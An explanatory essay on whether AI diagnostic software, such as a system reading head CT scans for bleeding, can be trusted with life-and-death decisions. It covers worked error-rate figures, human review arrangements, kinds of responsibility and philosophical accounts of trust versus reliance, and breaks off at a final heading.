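# Whether AI can be trusted with high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis, and what responsibility requires

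## An imagined brain scan, and what trust and responsibility mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes part in several kinds of high-stakes decision, including medical diagnosis. Software trained on large collections of past scans looks for tumours, blocked arteries or bleeding, and its output affects whom doctors treat, how soon, and whom they send home. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about how much of such a decision people may hand over to a machine. The disagreement is partly about accuracy, which researchers can measure, and partly about responsibility. A doctor who makes a fatal mistake has to explain it and may lose their licence, but neither happens to software. An imagined case helps separate the parts of the dispute.

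### The brain-scan case

A man comes to a hospital's emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. The emergency doctor orders a CT scan of his head, the usual way to look for bleeding inside the skull. An AI system analyses the images within minutes and reports no bleed. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, may also look at the images, depending on how the hospital organises the work. The emergency doctor sees a report of no bleed, judges the headache harmless and sends the man home. But he has a small bleed, which grows, and he dies two days later.

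This scenario is medically plausible. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, attribute about 28% of strokes worldwide to bleeding inside the skull. They add that small bleeds are hard to spot, particularly for less experienced scan readers, and that specialists can be scarce outside working hours.

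Several parties shaped what happened that evening, beginning years earlier with the developer. It chose the scans used to train and test the system, and it set a cut-off. Such systems typically compute a score for how likely a bleed is and report one only when the score is high enough, so a lower cut-off catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms. At the University Hospital of Würzburg, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection*, examined one system's confidence score as a possible threshold for clinical use. If the report gives only a yes or a no, a patient whose score is just under the cut-off gets the same "no bleed" result as a patient whose scan is plainly clean.

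The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decided whether the company could sell the product and for what purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency sorts devices into three classes of risk and has put most AI devices in the middle one. To sell a device in that class, the maker usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA also decides which later changes need a new review. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can file a plan of changes in advance and then make those changes without a new submission.

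The hospital chose this system over its competitors. It decided which scans to send through the system, whether to test it on the hospital's own patients first, how many radiologists to keep on duty at night, and whether any of them had to look at the scans. A radiologist who did look decided how carefully to do so. The emergency doctor decided how to examine the patient, whether to order the scan and whether to discharge him. Of these people, only the emergency doctor met the patient or could have kept him overnight despite the report.

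### Three arrangements for reading the scan

Under *independent reading*, the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result, and if the two differ, someone takes a second look. The man would have gone home only if the radiologist had missed the bleed too. Radiologists do miss bleeds. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of three AI systems in routine use in a city's radiology service, shows a small bleed on the right side of the head that the radiologist left out of the report. The AI detected part of it but got the type of bleed wrong.

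Under *sign-off*, the AI reads first and the radiologist confirms or overrides its result. For example, the software company Aidoc's First Read drafts the text of a chest X-ray report and leaves final approval to a clinician (Aidoc, 2026). In June 2026 the FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to get a product to patients sooner but does not permit its sale. In its announcement, Aidoc mentions automation bias as a known risk of such tools. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, or without looking for any. In the brain-scan case, the radiologist would have opened the images with "no bleed" already on the screen.

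Under *autonomous reading*, the AI's result takes effect without a doctor looking at the scan. The company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Only the reading is autonomous. In the brain-scan case, a doctor still decides to send the man home, but no one has looked at his scan.

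Some workflows fall between independent reading and sign-off. For example, some hospitals use AI to reorder the queue so that radiologists see suspicious scans first, though they still read every scan. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View*, the software flagged 1,829 of 8,723 head scans. Flagged outpatient scans waited about ten hours less than the others, while in the emergency department the difference was 12.5 minutes and may have been due to chance. A radiologist who knows why a scan was moved up the queue already knows the AI's result, so the reading is not fully independent.

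The FDA is considering whether a medical device's autonomy should affect how closely the agency reviews it. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which composes text or images. The paper sets no policy, but under the approach it discusses, scrutiny would rise with a device's clinical significance and autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

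### The numbers

The figures for this case are invented. The hospital runs 10,000 head scans through the system, and 200 of them show a bleed. The system's *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients a test flags, is 95% (190 of 200). Its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients a test clears, is 90% (8,820 of 9,800).

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
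| AI clears the scan | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The man in the case is one of the ten in the second row.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the system does on patients whose condition is already known. A doctor at work knows the result and wants to know the condition, which requires reading the table along its rows. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged patients who are healthy, here 980 of 1,170, or about 84%. The *false omission rate* is the share of cleared patients who are sick, here 10 of 8,830. Before the AI's result, a patient's chance of having a bleed is 1 in 50. A flag raises it to about 1 in 6, and a clear result lowers it to 1 in 883.

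The system has 90% specificity but is wrong about most of the patients it flags, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1. The tenth of healthy patients it wrongly flags outnumber all the sick patients. The same imbalance makes accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, a poor guide. The system's accuracy is 90.1%, but a program that reported "no bleed" for everybody would score 98% and miss all 200 bleeds.

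Both error rates therefore depend on how common bleeding is among the patients scanned. At Würzburg, Tombach and colleagues found a bleed in 10.5% of 2,960 head scans. With that share and the same sensitivity and specificity, the false discovery rate would drop to about 47%, and the false omission rate would rise to about 1 in 154. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, more than a quarter of the 1,071 scans read by one system showed a bleed. The system's sensitivity and specificity, 93% and 92%, were close to those in the imagined example, but fewer than a fifth of its flags were false, and about 1 in 39 of the patients it cleared had a bleed. A hospital needs to know how common bleeding is among the patients it scans, as well as a product's sensitivity and specificity, to judge how far to trust the results.

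With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the imagined system is about average at catching bleeds but gives somewhat too many false alarms. Pooling 51 studies, Alexopoulos and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, and for FDA-approved products 90.7% and 95.8%. But 95% is probably a little generous for a product in hospital use, where sensitivity can be much lower. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection and volume* found sensitivities from 68% to 100%, with weaker results in studies that followed patients forward than in those that reviewed old scans. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* describes an emergency setting where the software caught 84% of bleeds and radiologists still in training caught 96.4%.

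### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the man's death may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter et al., 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) quotes in a discussion of civilian harm in war, phrases each as a plain question.

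*Causal responsibility* concerns what made the death happen. The AI's wrong result is one cause, since the emergency doctor would presumably have kept the man in if the scan had been flagged. The discharge is another, as is the hospital's decision to use the system at night. The developer's cut-off is also a cause if the scan fell just below it. Being a cause doesn't imply fault, so software can be a cause of the death just as ice can be a cause of a car crash.

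*Role responsibility* concerns whose job it was to do something. The emergency doctor had to weigh the report against what the examination showed. The hospital presumably had to make sure that a tool it bought worked on its own patients. A radiologist had a duty to look at this scan under both independent reading and sign-off, but not under autonomous reading. The AI system had a task in all three arrangements but, on Porter and colleagues' account, no duty, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

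Roles can also be poorly defined before anyone makes a mistake. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, mentions roles that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. All three could happen in a hospital. Nobody may have the job of counting the bleeds the system misses. The radiologist and the emergency doctor may each assume the other is the safeguard. Or the emergency doctor may not know that reports after midnight come from the software alone.

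*Legal responsibility* concerns who must pay compensation or face some other sanction. The duty to compensate is called liability, and the rules vary from country to country. The sources differ slightly on whether legal responsibility requires causation. Porter and colleagues treat a causal contribution as necessary for legal liability, while *What's my role?* allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without one, as in the usual example of an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence. Whether the hospital helped to cause the death by employing a careless radiologist depends on how broadly one defines "cause".

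*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. Writers on the subject generally hold that it requires helping to cause the outcome and something more. Suppose two radiologists each confirm "no bleed" under sign-off. One takes five seconds, while the other studies every image but misses a bleed too faint for anyone to see. Both had the same role and helped to cause the death, but it is fitting to blame only the hurried one. It would also be fitting to blame a developer who knew that the system missed small bleeds and didn't disclose it. If everyone acted reasonably and the man still died, there may be nobody to blame. Some philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions.

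Answerability and accountability are easy to confuse with blame. *Answerability* is being able, and rightly expected, to give one's reasons for a decision to the people it affects. When the man's widow asks why the hospital sent him home, the emergency doctor can tell her, without admitting wrongdoing, that the examination was normal and the scan report clear. Under autonomous reading, though, no one at the hospital can give her their reasons for thinking the scan looked clear, because no one there had formed a view of it. *Accountability* is an arrangement under which a named party must explain an outcome and face consequences for it. A hospital can create it, for instance, by making its head of radiology accountable for every report the software files, whether or not that person would deserve blame.

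### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will work, as a nurse does with a thermometer. *Trust* is reliance plus something more, and philosophers dispute whether the addition is goodwill, a commitment or a readiness to stop checking. *Trustworthiness* is the quality of deserving trust, and people's trust does not always match it. A doctor may trust a system that misses every third bleed and distrust one that misses hardly any. *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper by Beger (2025), likens delegating to medical AI to a bet that the system is well designed and well tested. In Beger's view, patients' trust in clinicians also draws on the knowledge that a person will answer for the outcome. On that description, the emergency doctor relied on the AI and the man trusted the doctor. If he had never heard of the AI, he was also unknowingly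 trusting the doctor's judgement about when to rely on a machine.

### AI in clinics in 2026

Most American doctors now use some AI at work, though few use it to diagnose. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The American Medical Association's press release (2026) gave the better-known figure of 81% who "use AI in their practices", but that includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common application was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years before. Clear rules on liability ranked first among the regulatory actions that would increase the doctors' trust in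 AI and make them more likely to adopt it.

IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices stood at 1,614 after its update of 4 September 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives the same total and counts 1,230 of the devices under radiology. None of them uses generative AI. The FDA cautions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related words in their public summaries.

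A device on the list has met the FDA's requirements for sale, but hospitals may not use it, and patients may not do better where it is used. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced 1,357 devices through trial registries and journals and found that three had undergone a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

### The question and four answers to it

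People disagree about whether an AI system may make all or most of a life-or-death decision when it cannot be held responsible as a doctor can. One view is that no one should trust it with such decisions, because whoever makes them must be able to answer for them. Defenders of reliability reply that trust can rest on a good record under known conditions, as it arguably does with much else in medicine that patients cannot question. A third view is that accuracy should decide, so if the machine misses fewer bleeds than the radiologist without raising too many false alarms, it should read the scan. People who hold this view argue that keeping the radiologist in charge so that there is someone to blame will lead to more deaths. A fourth view is that patients are owed a decision by a human being, even where a machine would do as well or better.

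## The argument that AI cannot answer for its decisions and so cannot be trusted with them

A patient in an emergency department cannot read his own scan or test the hospital's software, so he has to put his life in someone else's hands. According to one line of argument, those hands must belong to someone who can answer for what happens to him, which a machine cannot do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

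1. People should entrust a life-and-death decision only to someone who can answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision requires being able to bear obligations to the person it affects, and being a fitting target of blame for failing to meet them.
3. AI systems cannot bear obligations and are not fitting targets of blame.
4. Therefore people may rely on AI systems but cannot trust them with life-and-death decisions, and should not let them hold such decisions.

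Here, holding a decision means being the one whose judgement settles it. Answering for a decision requires more than answerability, which means giving reasons. If the hospital's software had printed an explanation of why it found no bleed, the widow would have some reasons for the finding, but the software would still not be someone who had owed her husband a careful look and failed him.

The argument does not depend on how often AI makes mistakes, so more accurate software does not weaken it. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on governing autonomous AI in clinics, similarly argues that performing like a physician is different from being accountable like one. It therefore proposes "ethical redlines", kinds of clinical decision that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes.

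### Relying on someone and trusting them

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley makes the fullest case for the distinction between reliance and trust in premise 4. Hatherley argues that thermometers and stethoscopes hardly affect trust, because the patient trusts the doctor who interprets them. The problem starts when software outperforms the doctor, and it grows as the software improves. A doctor who knows of a more accurate source than herself ought to defer to it, and if she does, she increasingly passes on the software's diagnoses. Her patients may believe they are trusting her, but their diagnosis depends on the software.

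Hatherley gives two reasons why trust matters. It has practical benefits, since patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment. It is also valuable in itself, because a sick person is vulnerable and the doctor has power over them. That power gives the doctor a fiduciary obligation, a duty to use it for the patient's benefit. Hatherley considers only trust between people, not trust in institutions such as hospitals.

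Two examples in the paper illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and plans to break in next Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, makes an appointment with the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane to go out.

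Philosophers have distinguished trust from mere reliance in several ways. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as reliance on another person's good will, as opposed to their habits, fear or self-interest. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They trust him if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one morning they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts can be let down or even betrayed when things go wrong, so Baier describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

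Baier also treats trust as having three parts, in that one person trusts another with some particular thing. The person trusted usually has some discretion over how to look after it, within limits that both sides understand. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has overstepped those limits, even if he meant well. The man in the emergency department likewise put his life in the doctor's care and left her to judge which tests he needed and whether he could go home. This account lends some support to premise 1. Nobody can write down in advance everything a doctor should do with that discretion, so the patient needs some other assurance that she will use it for his good.

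Karen Jones, in a 1996 paper that Hatherley quotes, agrees that trust involves optimism about someone's goodwill. She adds the expectation that the other person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Her later paper, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, explains why people need such a concept. A town can build embankments against a river, but the river cannot take into account that the town is counting on it to stay within them. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do. Humans can also treat someone's dependence on them as a reason to act. Jones therefore defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to being counted on.

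Trust requires less warmth on Russell Hardin's account. I trust you when I believe that my interests are "encapsulated" in yours, meaning that you take them into account because they are mine. A doctor who looks after a patient well because she wants to keep him as a patient could qualify, but a machine could not. "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton," Hardin wrote in a passage that Hatherley quotes. He included automatons built to discover and serve his interests.

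### Motives and obligations

Hatherley's first argument against trusting AI follows from these accounts. AI systems have no motives, so they have no goodwill towards the patient and no interests that could include the patient's, and they cannot be moved by someone's reliance on them. In the brain-scan case, a radiologist who heard that the man lived alone and would go home based on her report might look at the images again, but the software would give those images the same score whoever was depending on it.

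This argument from motives has two weaknesses: it relies on a demanding idea of trust, and philosophers have not agreed on what trust is. Hatherley maintains that AI cannot properly be trusted on any familiar philosophical account, but *From Trust to Trustworthiness* describes "a whole menu" of accounts, the thinnest of which equate trust with reliance. Jones sees no sign of convergence, because people's intuitions about test cases differ. But she objects that the thin accounts lump together too many kinds of dependence to explain anything, including why people cooperate.

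The argument's other weakness is that it also excludes some people. Imagine a meticulous night radiologist who works only for the fee and feels nothing for the patients, whom she never meets. On Baier's account, it would be a mistake to trust her in the full sense. Yet few patients would want the hospital to take her off the rota, and they could blame her if she missed a bleed through carelessness. So goodwill, though desirable in a doctor, can't be what qualifies someone to read a scan.

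Hatherley's second argument, from obligations, avoids this difficulty. It draws on accounts in which I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. This kind of trust obliges the other person at least to try. There are exceptions, such as trusting a dermatologist friend to take out your wisdom teeth, which the friend is not competent to do and presumably does not want to do. But doctors have in general accepted the obligation, and the indifferent radiologist has it as much as any other doctor.

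Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot be answerable for its decisions. If a system's misdiagnosis led to a patient's avoidable death, blaming the system would be misguided. People would instead blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Trusting an AI is like trusting the sun to rise, which we can expect with complete confidence even though the sun has no obligation to rise.

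The misdiagnosis example supports premise 3 fairly well for today's diagnostic software, but it also gives some reason to doubt premise 1. If people can look to the designers and the hospital, there may be someone who can answer for the decision, and a defender of the software could say that this is enough. The dispute is then over whether whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, or whether another party can do so instead. Hatherley does not settle this and does not conclude that AI should never be entrusted with a decision. He recommends speaking of "reliable" rather than "trustworthy" AI, and warns that patients who come to depend on AI may lose opportunities for trusting relationships. That loss counts against using AI, but a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it. A prohibition would also require premise 1, which needs its own defence.

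Other philosophers have tried to defend the idea of trusting AI by tracing that trust back to people. Georg Starke and colleagues suggest that we may trust a medical system because we trust those who develop and regulate it. Philip Nickel argues that when makers invite doctors to trust a system, they commit themselves to ensuring that it performs as it should. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, answers that these accounts describe trust in developers. Developers' motives do not belong to the system, just as a carpenter may build a table to impress his family without the table wishing to impress anyone. Nor is believing that a system ought to work enough for trust, since people believe the same of an automatic pencil sharpener.

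Hatherley also argues, following the philosopher Mark Ryan, that calling AI trustworthy does harm because it credits AI with motives and duties it lacks, which makes it easier for companies, hospitals and doctors to distance themselves from responsibility when something goes wrong. He predicts that patients who notice this will trust their doctors less. He supports this prediction about people's behavior with argument rather than data. But it does fit the brain-scan case, where a hospital that told the widow its "trusted AI" had made a mistake would draw attention away from its own decision to leave the scan to software overnight.

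### A version from the clinic

In October 2026 two doctors, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, defended a similar position in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at certain tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases and health records. In his own essay, *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* (CNA), Parsons cites an April 2026 study of o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones had long since overtaken. The model was right on 78% of complex published cases and did better than experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients.

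In their view, the doctor still handles management, which means deciding what to do once the diagnosis is known. Parsons's essay illustrates this with two men of 68, Marcus and Tomas, who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at some risk of incontinence and changes in sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study that followed more than 82,000 men for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whichever course they chose, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who waited. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear the thought of an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the cancer does, and he has seen a friend come out of radiation diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring, and neither this nor Marcus's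 choice could be marked wrong on a benchmark.

Parsons and Rodman add that real patients often differ from those in the trials behind medical guidelines, so departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that ...". They call this accountability the clinician's enduring role, but they say she truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out. This is a reply to the defender who would let the hospital or the developer answer for the software, since a person who signs for a decision she never thought about does not own it in their sense.

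They support the position partly by claiming that a doctor who knows she will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose" (UVA Research News). That is plausible, but researchers could test it, and if patients did better under the machine's choices, this reason would be much weaker. Having a stake can also distort judgement, as when a doctor who fears a lawsuit orders scans her patient does not need.

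They also argue on moral grounds that someone who exposes a patient to a risk owes him an account of it, whatever the average results. Only this moral claim supports premise 1 in the strong form the argument needs, where greater accuracy makes no difference. It also relies more on intuition than the rest of their case does, and a patient who cares above all about surviving may not share that intuition.

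The American Medical Association has taken a similar position. Its *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) describes a profession that has adopted new tools throughout its history while keeping its core responsibilities. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that physicians remain ultimately responsible under this framework for making decisions that reflect patients' goals, although the aim is not to keep every task they perform today. The association represents doctors and has an interest in the matter, so its endorsement is better evidence of what the profession wants than of whether the argument is sound.

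### Which arrangements the argument rules out

Independent reading passes easily because the radiologist forms her own view of the scan, owes the man a careful reading, and could fittingly be blamed for a careless one. The software works as an extra check. The arrangement would fail only if the hospital routinely let the AI's result prevail whenever the two disagreed, because the software would then be making the decision in exactly the cases where it matters who makes it.

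Sign-off is harder to judge. Officially, the radiologist makes the decision. She meets Parsons and Rodman's condition if she studies the images before agreeing with the software, but not if she confirms "no bleed" after five seconds. In the second case, the man's family could rightly blame her, so someone can answer for his death, but he was still sent home on the software's judgement. The argument therefore rules out sign-off where it has become a formality.

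Disagreeing with the software can also carry risks. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. They conclude that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot depend on it as a failsafe. Premise 1 requires a decision-maker who can answer for the decision, and a doctor who takes the blame but has little freedom to disagree fits that role poorly.

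The argument applies most obviously to autonomous reading of scans. Defenders of the practice can reply that the emergency doctor still makes the life-and-death decision, which is whether to send the man home. Parsons and Rodman's own division of labour seems to support this reply, since reading a scan is diagnosis and discharging a patient is management.

The strength of this reply depends on what other evidence the emergency doctor has. With the invented figures, only 1 in 883 of the patients the software clears has a bleed, so a sensible doctor will discharge the man unless something in her examination alarms her. When she does, the software has effectively made the decision. She would also depend on the report under the other two arrangements, but a radiologist who owed the man a careful reading would be answerable for it. The argument therefore rules out autonomous reading wherever a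 "no bleed" result normally determines what happens to the patient, but allows it where the result is one consideration among several and the doctor often has grounds to go against it.

Parsons and Rodman would not accept making the head of radiology accountable for every report, because that person would never have looked at the man's scan or thought about his case. The American College of Physicians is a little more permissive. Its ethics guidance, as epocrates summarises it, would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for low-risk and low-complexity decisions, and only if a clinician could always step in. Reading a head scan for a sudden, severe headache would not qualify, because it is not low-risk.

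The objection applies mainly to the patients whom the software clears. If the hospital sent every flagged scan to a radiologist, a person would make the decision for those 1,170 patients. No one would look at the scans of the other 8,830, including the ten patients whose bleeds the software missed.

### Two claims behind the conclusion

Premise 3 is a claim about what AI systems are, while premises 1 and 2 depend on a claim about what it takes to trust someone with a decision. The conclusion needs both claims, so anyone who rejects either can resist it, but the two claims call for quite different replies.

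Starke and colleagues dispute the claim about AI. They borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, the Berlin key, which tenants could remove from the lock only after pushing it through the door and locking the door from the other side. They argue that the key was in a sense an agent, because it influenced what people did, and that medical AI is an agent in the same sense. Hatherley replies that influencing people does not give an object motives or obligations. That seems right about keys and about software that scores head scans. But premise 3 could be true of present systems and false of later ones. If a future AI cared about its patients and could owe them something, the argument would give no reason to keep decisions from it. Whether such a system is possible depends on what moral agency requires.

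The claim about trust can be challenged even if AI systems never have motives or duties. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò define a simple kind of trust as relying on a system without gathering further information about how well it works, and people can trust a machine in this sense. A critic can also accept Hatherley's account of trust but deny that life-and-death decisions require it. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm, without anyone's approval. If it fails to act, the patient can die. Yet it would be strange to tell patients that they ought to refuse one because it has no goodwill or obligations.

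A defender of the argument will say that a cardiologist chose and programmed the device and answers for both choices. But the hospital could say much the same about its scan-reading software, so the defender has to find a difference between the two, and discretion is a plausible one. The cardiologist sets the heart rate at which the defibrillator responds and can explain the rule to the patient beforehand, whereas nobody at the hospital could have told the man how the software would classify a faint shadow on his scan.

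## The argument that trust can rest on reliability

Defenders of reliability argue that people may entrust a life-and-death decision to something that cannot answer for it. In their view, a hospital can trust software to classify a scan if it knows how often the software is right about scans of that kind, even if nobody there can predict the result for a particular scan.

### Relying without checking

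Someone who trusts a colleague with a task does not keep checking her work. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) builds a definition of trust on this observation. *Simple trust* is the willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering further information, as when a tourist follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give good reason to rely on it unchecked. People can have either without the other. For example, two colleagues whose countries have been at war may each know from experience that the other does good work and still be unable to stop checking it. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the belief and the willingness, and Ferrario and colleagues think it is what most people mean by "trust".

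These definitions do not mention goodwill. Either a friend's kindness or a machine's accuracy can be a reason to stop checking. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) apply this idea to medical AI in *Trust does not need to be human*, a reply to Hatherley, who had argued that AI lacks the motives and obligations that trust requires. They say his conclusion depends on assuming that trust describes relations between humans. They do not claim that AI has obligations. In the earlier paper, they accept that it would be unreasonable to morally expect anything of present systems, and they prefer a definition of trust that doesn't involve such expectations.

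Defining trust so that people can trust machines leaves open when they should. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes four doctors who use the same kind of system. One has worked with it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers, so she now checks it very little. A more cautious colleague believes that it does what its makers promise, but only under supervision, and keeps checking it. An enthusiast has stopped checking because other doctors praised the system or because it is pleasant to use. The last doctor started work a few days ago and checks everything because she has no basis yet for checking less. On an ordinary day the first doctor and the enthusiast behave alike, but only the first has good reason to check so little.

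For Ferrario and colleagues, the person trusting a system needs to believe that it will work reliably enough without supervision to be worth relying on. The system's record does not have to guarantee this. With the invented figures for the brain-scan case, a radiologist who reread all the cleared scans would read 883 for each bleed she found, even if she missed none. A hospital short of radiologists might conclude that their time was better spent elsewhere.

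But the hospital saves the radiologist's time, while the patient bears the risk. The account explains when people may reasonably stop checking something they depend on themselves. It is less clear that it explains when they may stop checking on someone else's behalf, which is usually the question that matters in a hospital.

### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen also argues that we can trust objects. To trust something, in Nguyen's sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker on firm ground trusts it and thinks about other things. When she crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, she examines the ground before each step. She still relies on it, because she has to put her weight somewhere, but she no longer trusts it. Trust in this sense is a general disposition, so a person can have an occasional doubt about something and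 still trust it.

Baier treated the possibility of betrayal as the mark of real trust. Nguyen accepts this test and argues that trust in objects can meet it. Climbers feel something much sharper than disappointment at a bad rope, and people who have lived through earthquakes write about no longer trusting the ground. On Nguyen's account, when we stop questioning a thing we make it part of our own thinking and acting, so its failure feels like being let down by our memory or hands. Nguyen does not suggest that a rope deserves moral criticism, or that this kind of trust replaces the kind we have in people.

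Nguyen distinguishes trust in an object from trust in whoever made it, using the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope. The climber needs to know what that rope has been through, and the manufacturer's good intentions won't help her. Similarly, a hospital's scan-reading software may do badly on the hospital's own scanners even if the developer is entirely honest.

Nguyen makes a good case that people can do more than rely on a machine, but his account describes a state of mind that can be dangerous. A radiologist who confirms "no bleed" after five seconds has stopped questioning the software, and from the outside her trust looks just like automation bias. The Prindle Institute's summary of a podcast interview, *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, warns that people who trust their devices unquestioningly do not recognise how vulnerable this makes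 them to large companies. Telling good unquestioning trust from bad requires something like Ferrario and colleagues' condition that the thing deserve it.

### Mainz's objections to Hatherley

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley. The first is that AI can be trustworthy on at least one existing account of trust. Mark Coeckelbergh's account covers artificial agents as well as people, and it defines a trustworthy artificial agent as one that people believe will do what it is supposed to do. This objection fairly corrects Hatherley's claim that AI fails on every familiar account, but does little more. As Mainz states the definition, trustworthiness is a matter of what people believe, so a dangerous AI scan reader with an excellent reputation would qualify. Mainz also takes no position on whether the account reduces trust to reliability.

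Mainz's second objection works even if Coeckelbergh is wrong and trust does require motives that machines don't have. He compares complaining about this lack to criticising a beloved vintage sports car for not loving you back. In his view, people mostly care whether the system is accurate and consistent, although he adds in a footnote that they should also care about such things as bias.

This seems right about motives, as the example of the indifferent night radiologist suggested, but it is less convincing about answerability. The car's owner loses nothing he could reasonably have expected, whereas the dead man's widow could reasonably expect somebody to account for the reading that sent her husband home. Mainz's "mostly" allows for this, but he does not say how much it should count. His further claim that doctors are obliged, all things considered, to follow an algorithm that consistently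 outperforms them needs its own argument.

The third objection is to Hatherley's claim that a patient's trust can place an obligation on a doctor. In Mainz's counterexample, Dr. Jones and his patient Smith are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only if he receives blood from his daughter. He refuses, and trusts Jones not to tell Smith's wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Jones welcomes this trust and says nothing, and Smith dies. If trust created obligations, Jones would have been morally bound to keep the secret, which Mainz finds implausible.

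The example is not decisive. Many people would say the doctor has a moral duty of confidentiality here, and Hatherley could answer that Smith's trust created a real obligation, though other considerations might outweigh it. Mainz may still be right that any such duty has another source, such as the doctor's role. But that would not help the defender of AI much, because a radiologist's role gives her duties to patients whether or not they trust her, while the software has no duties at all.

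### Whether the word matters

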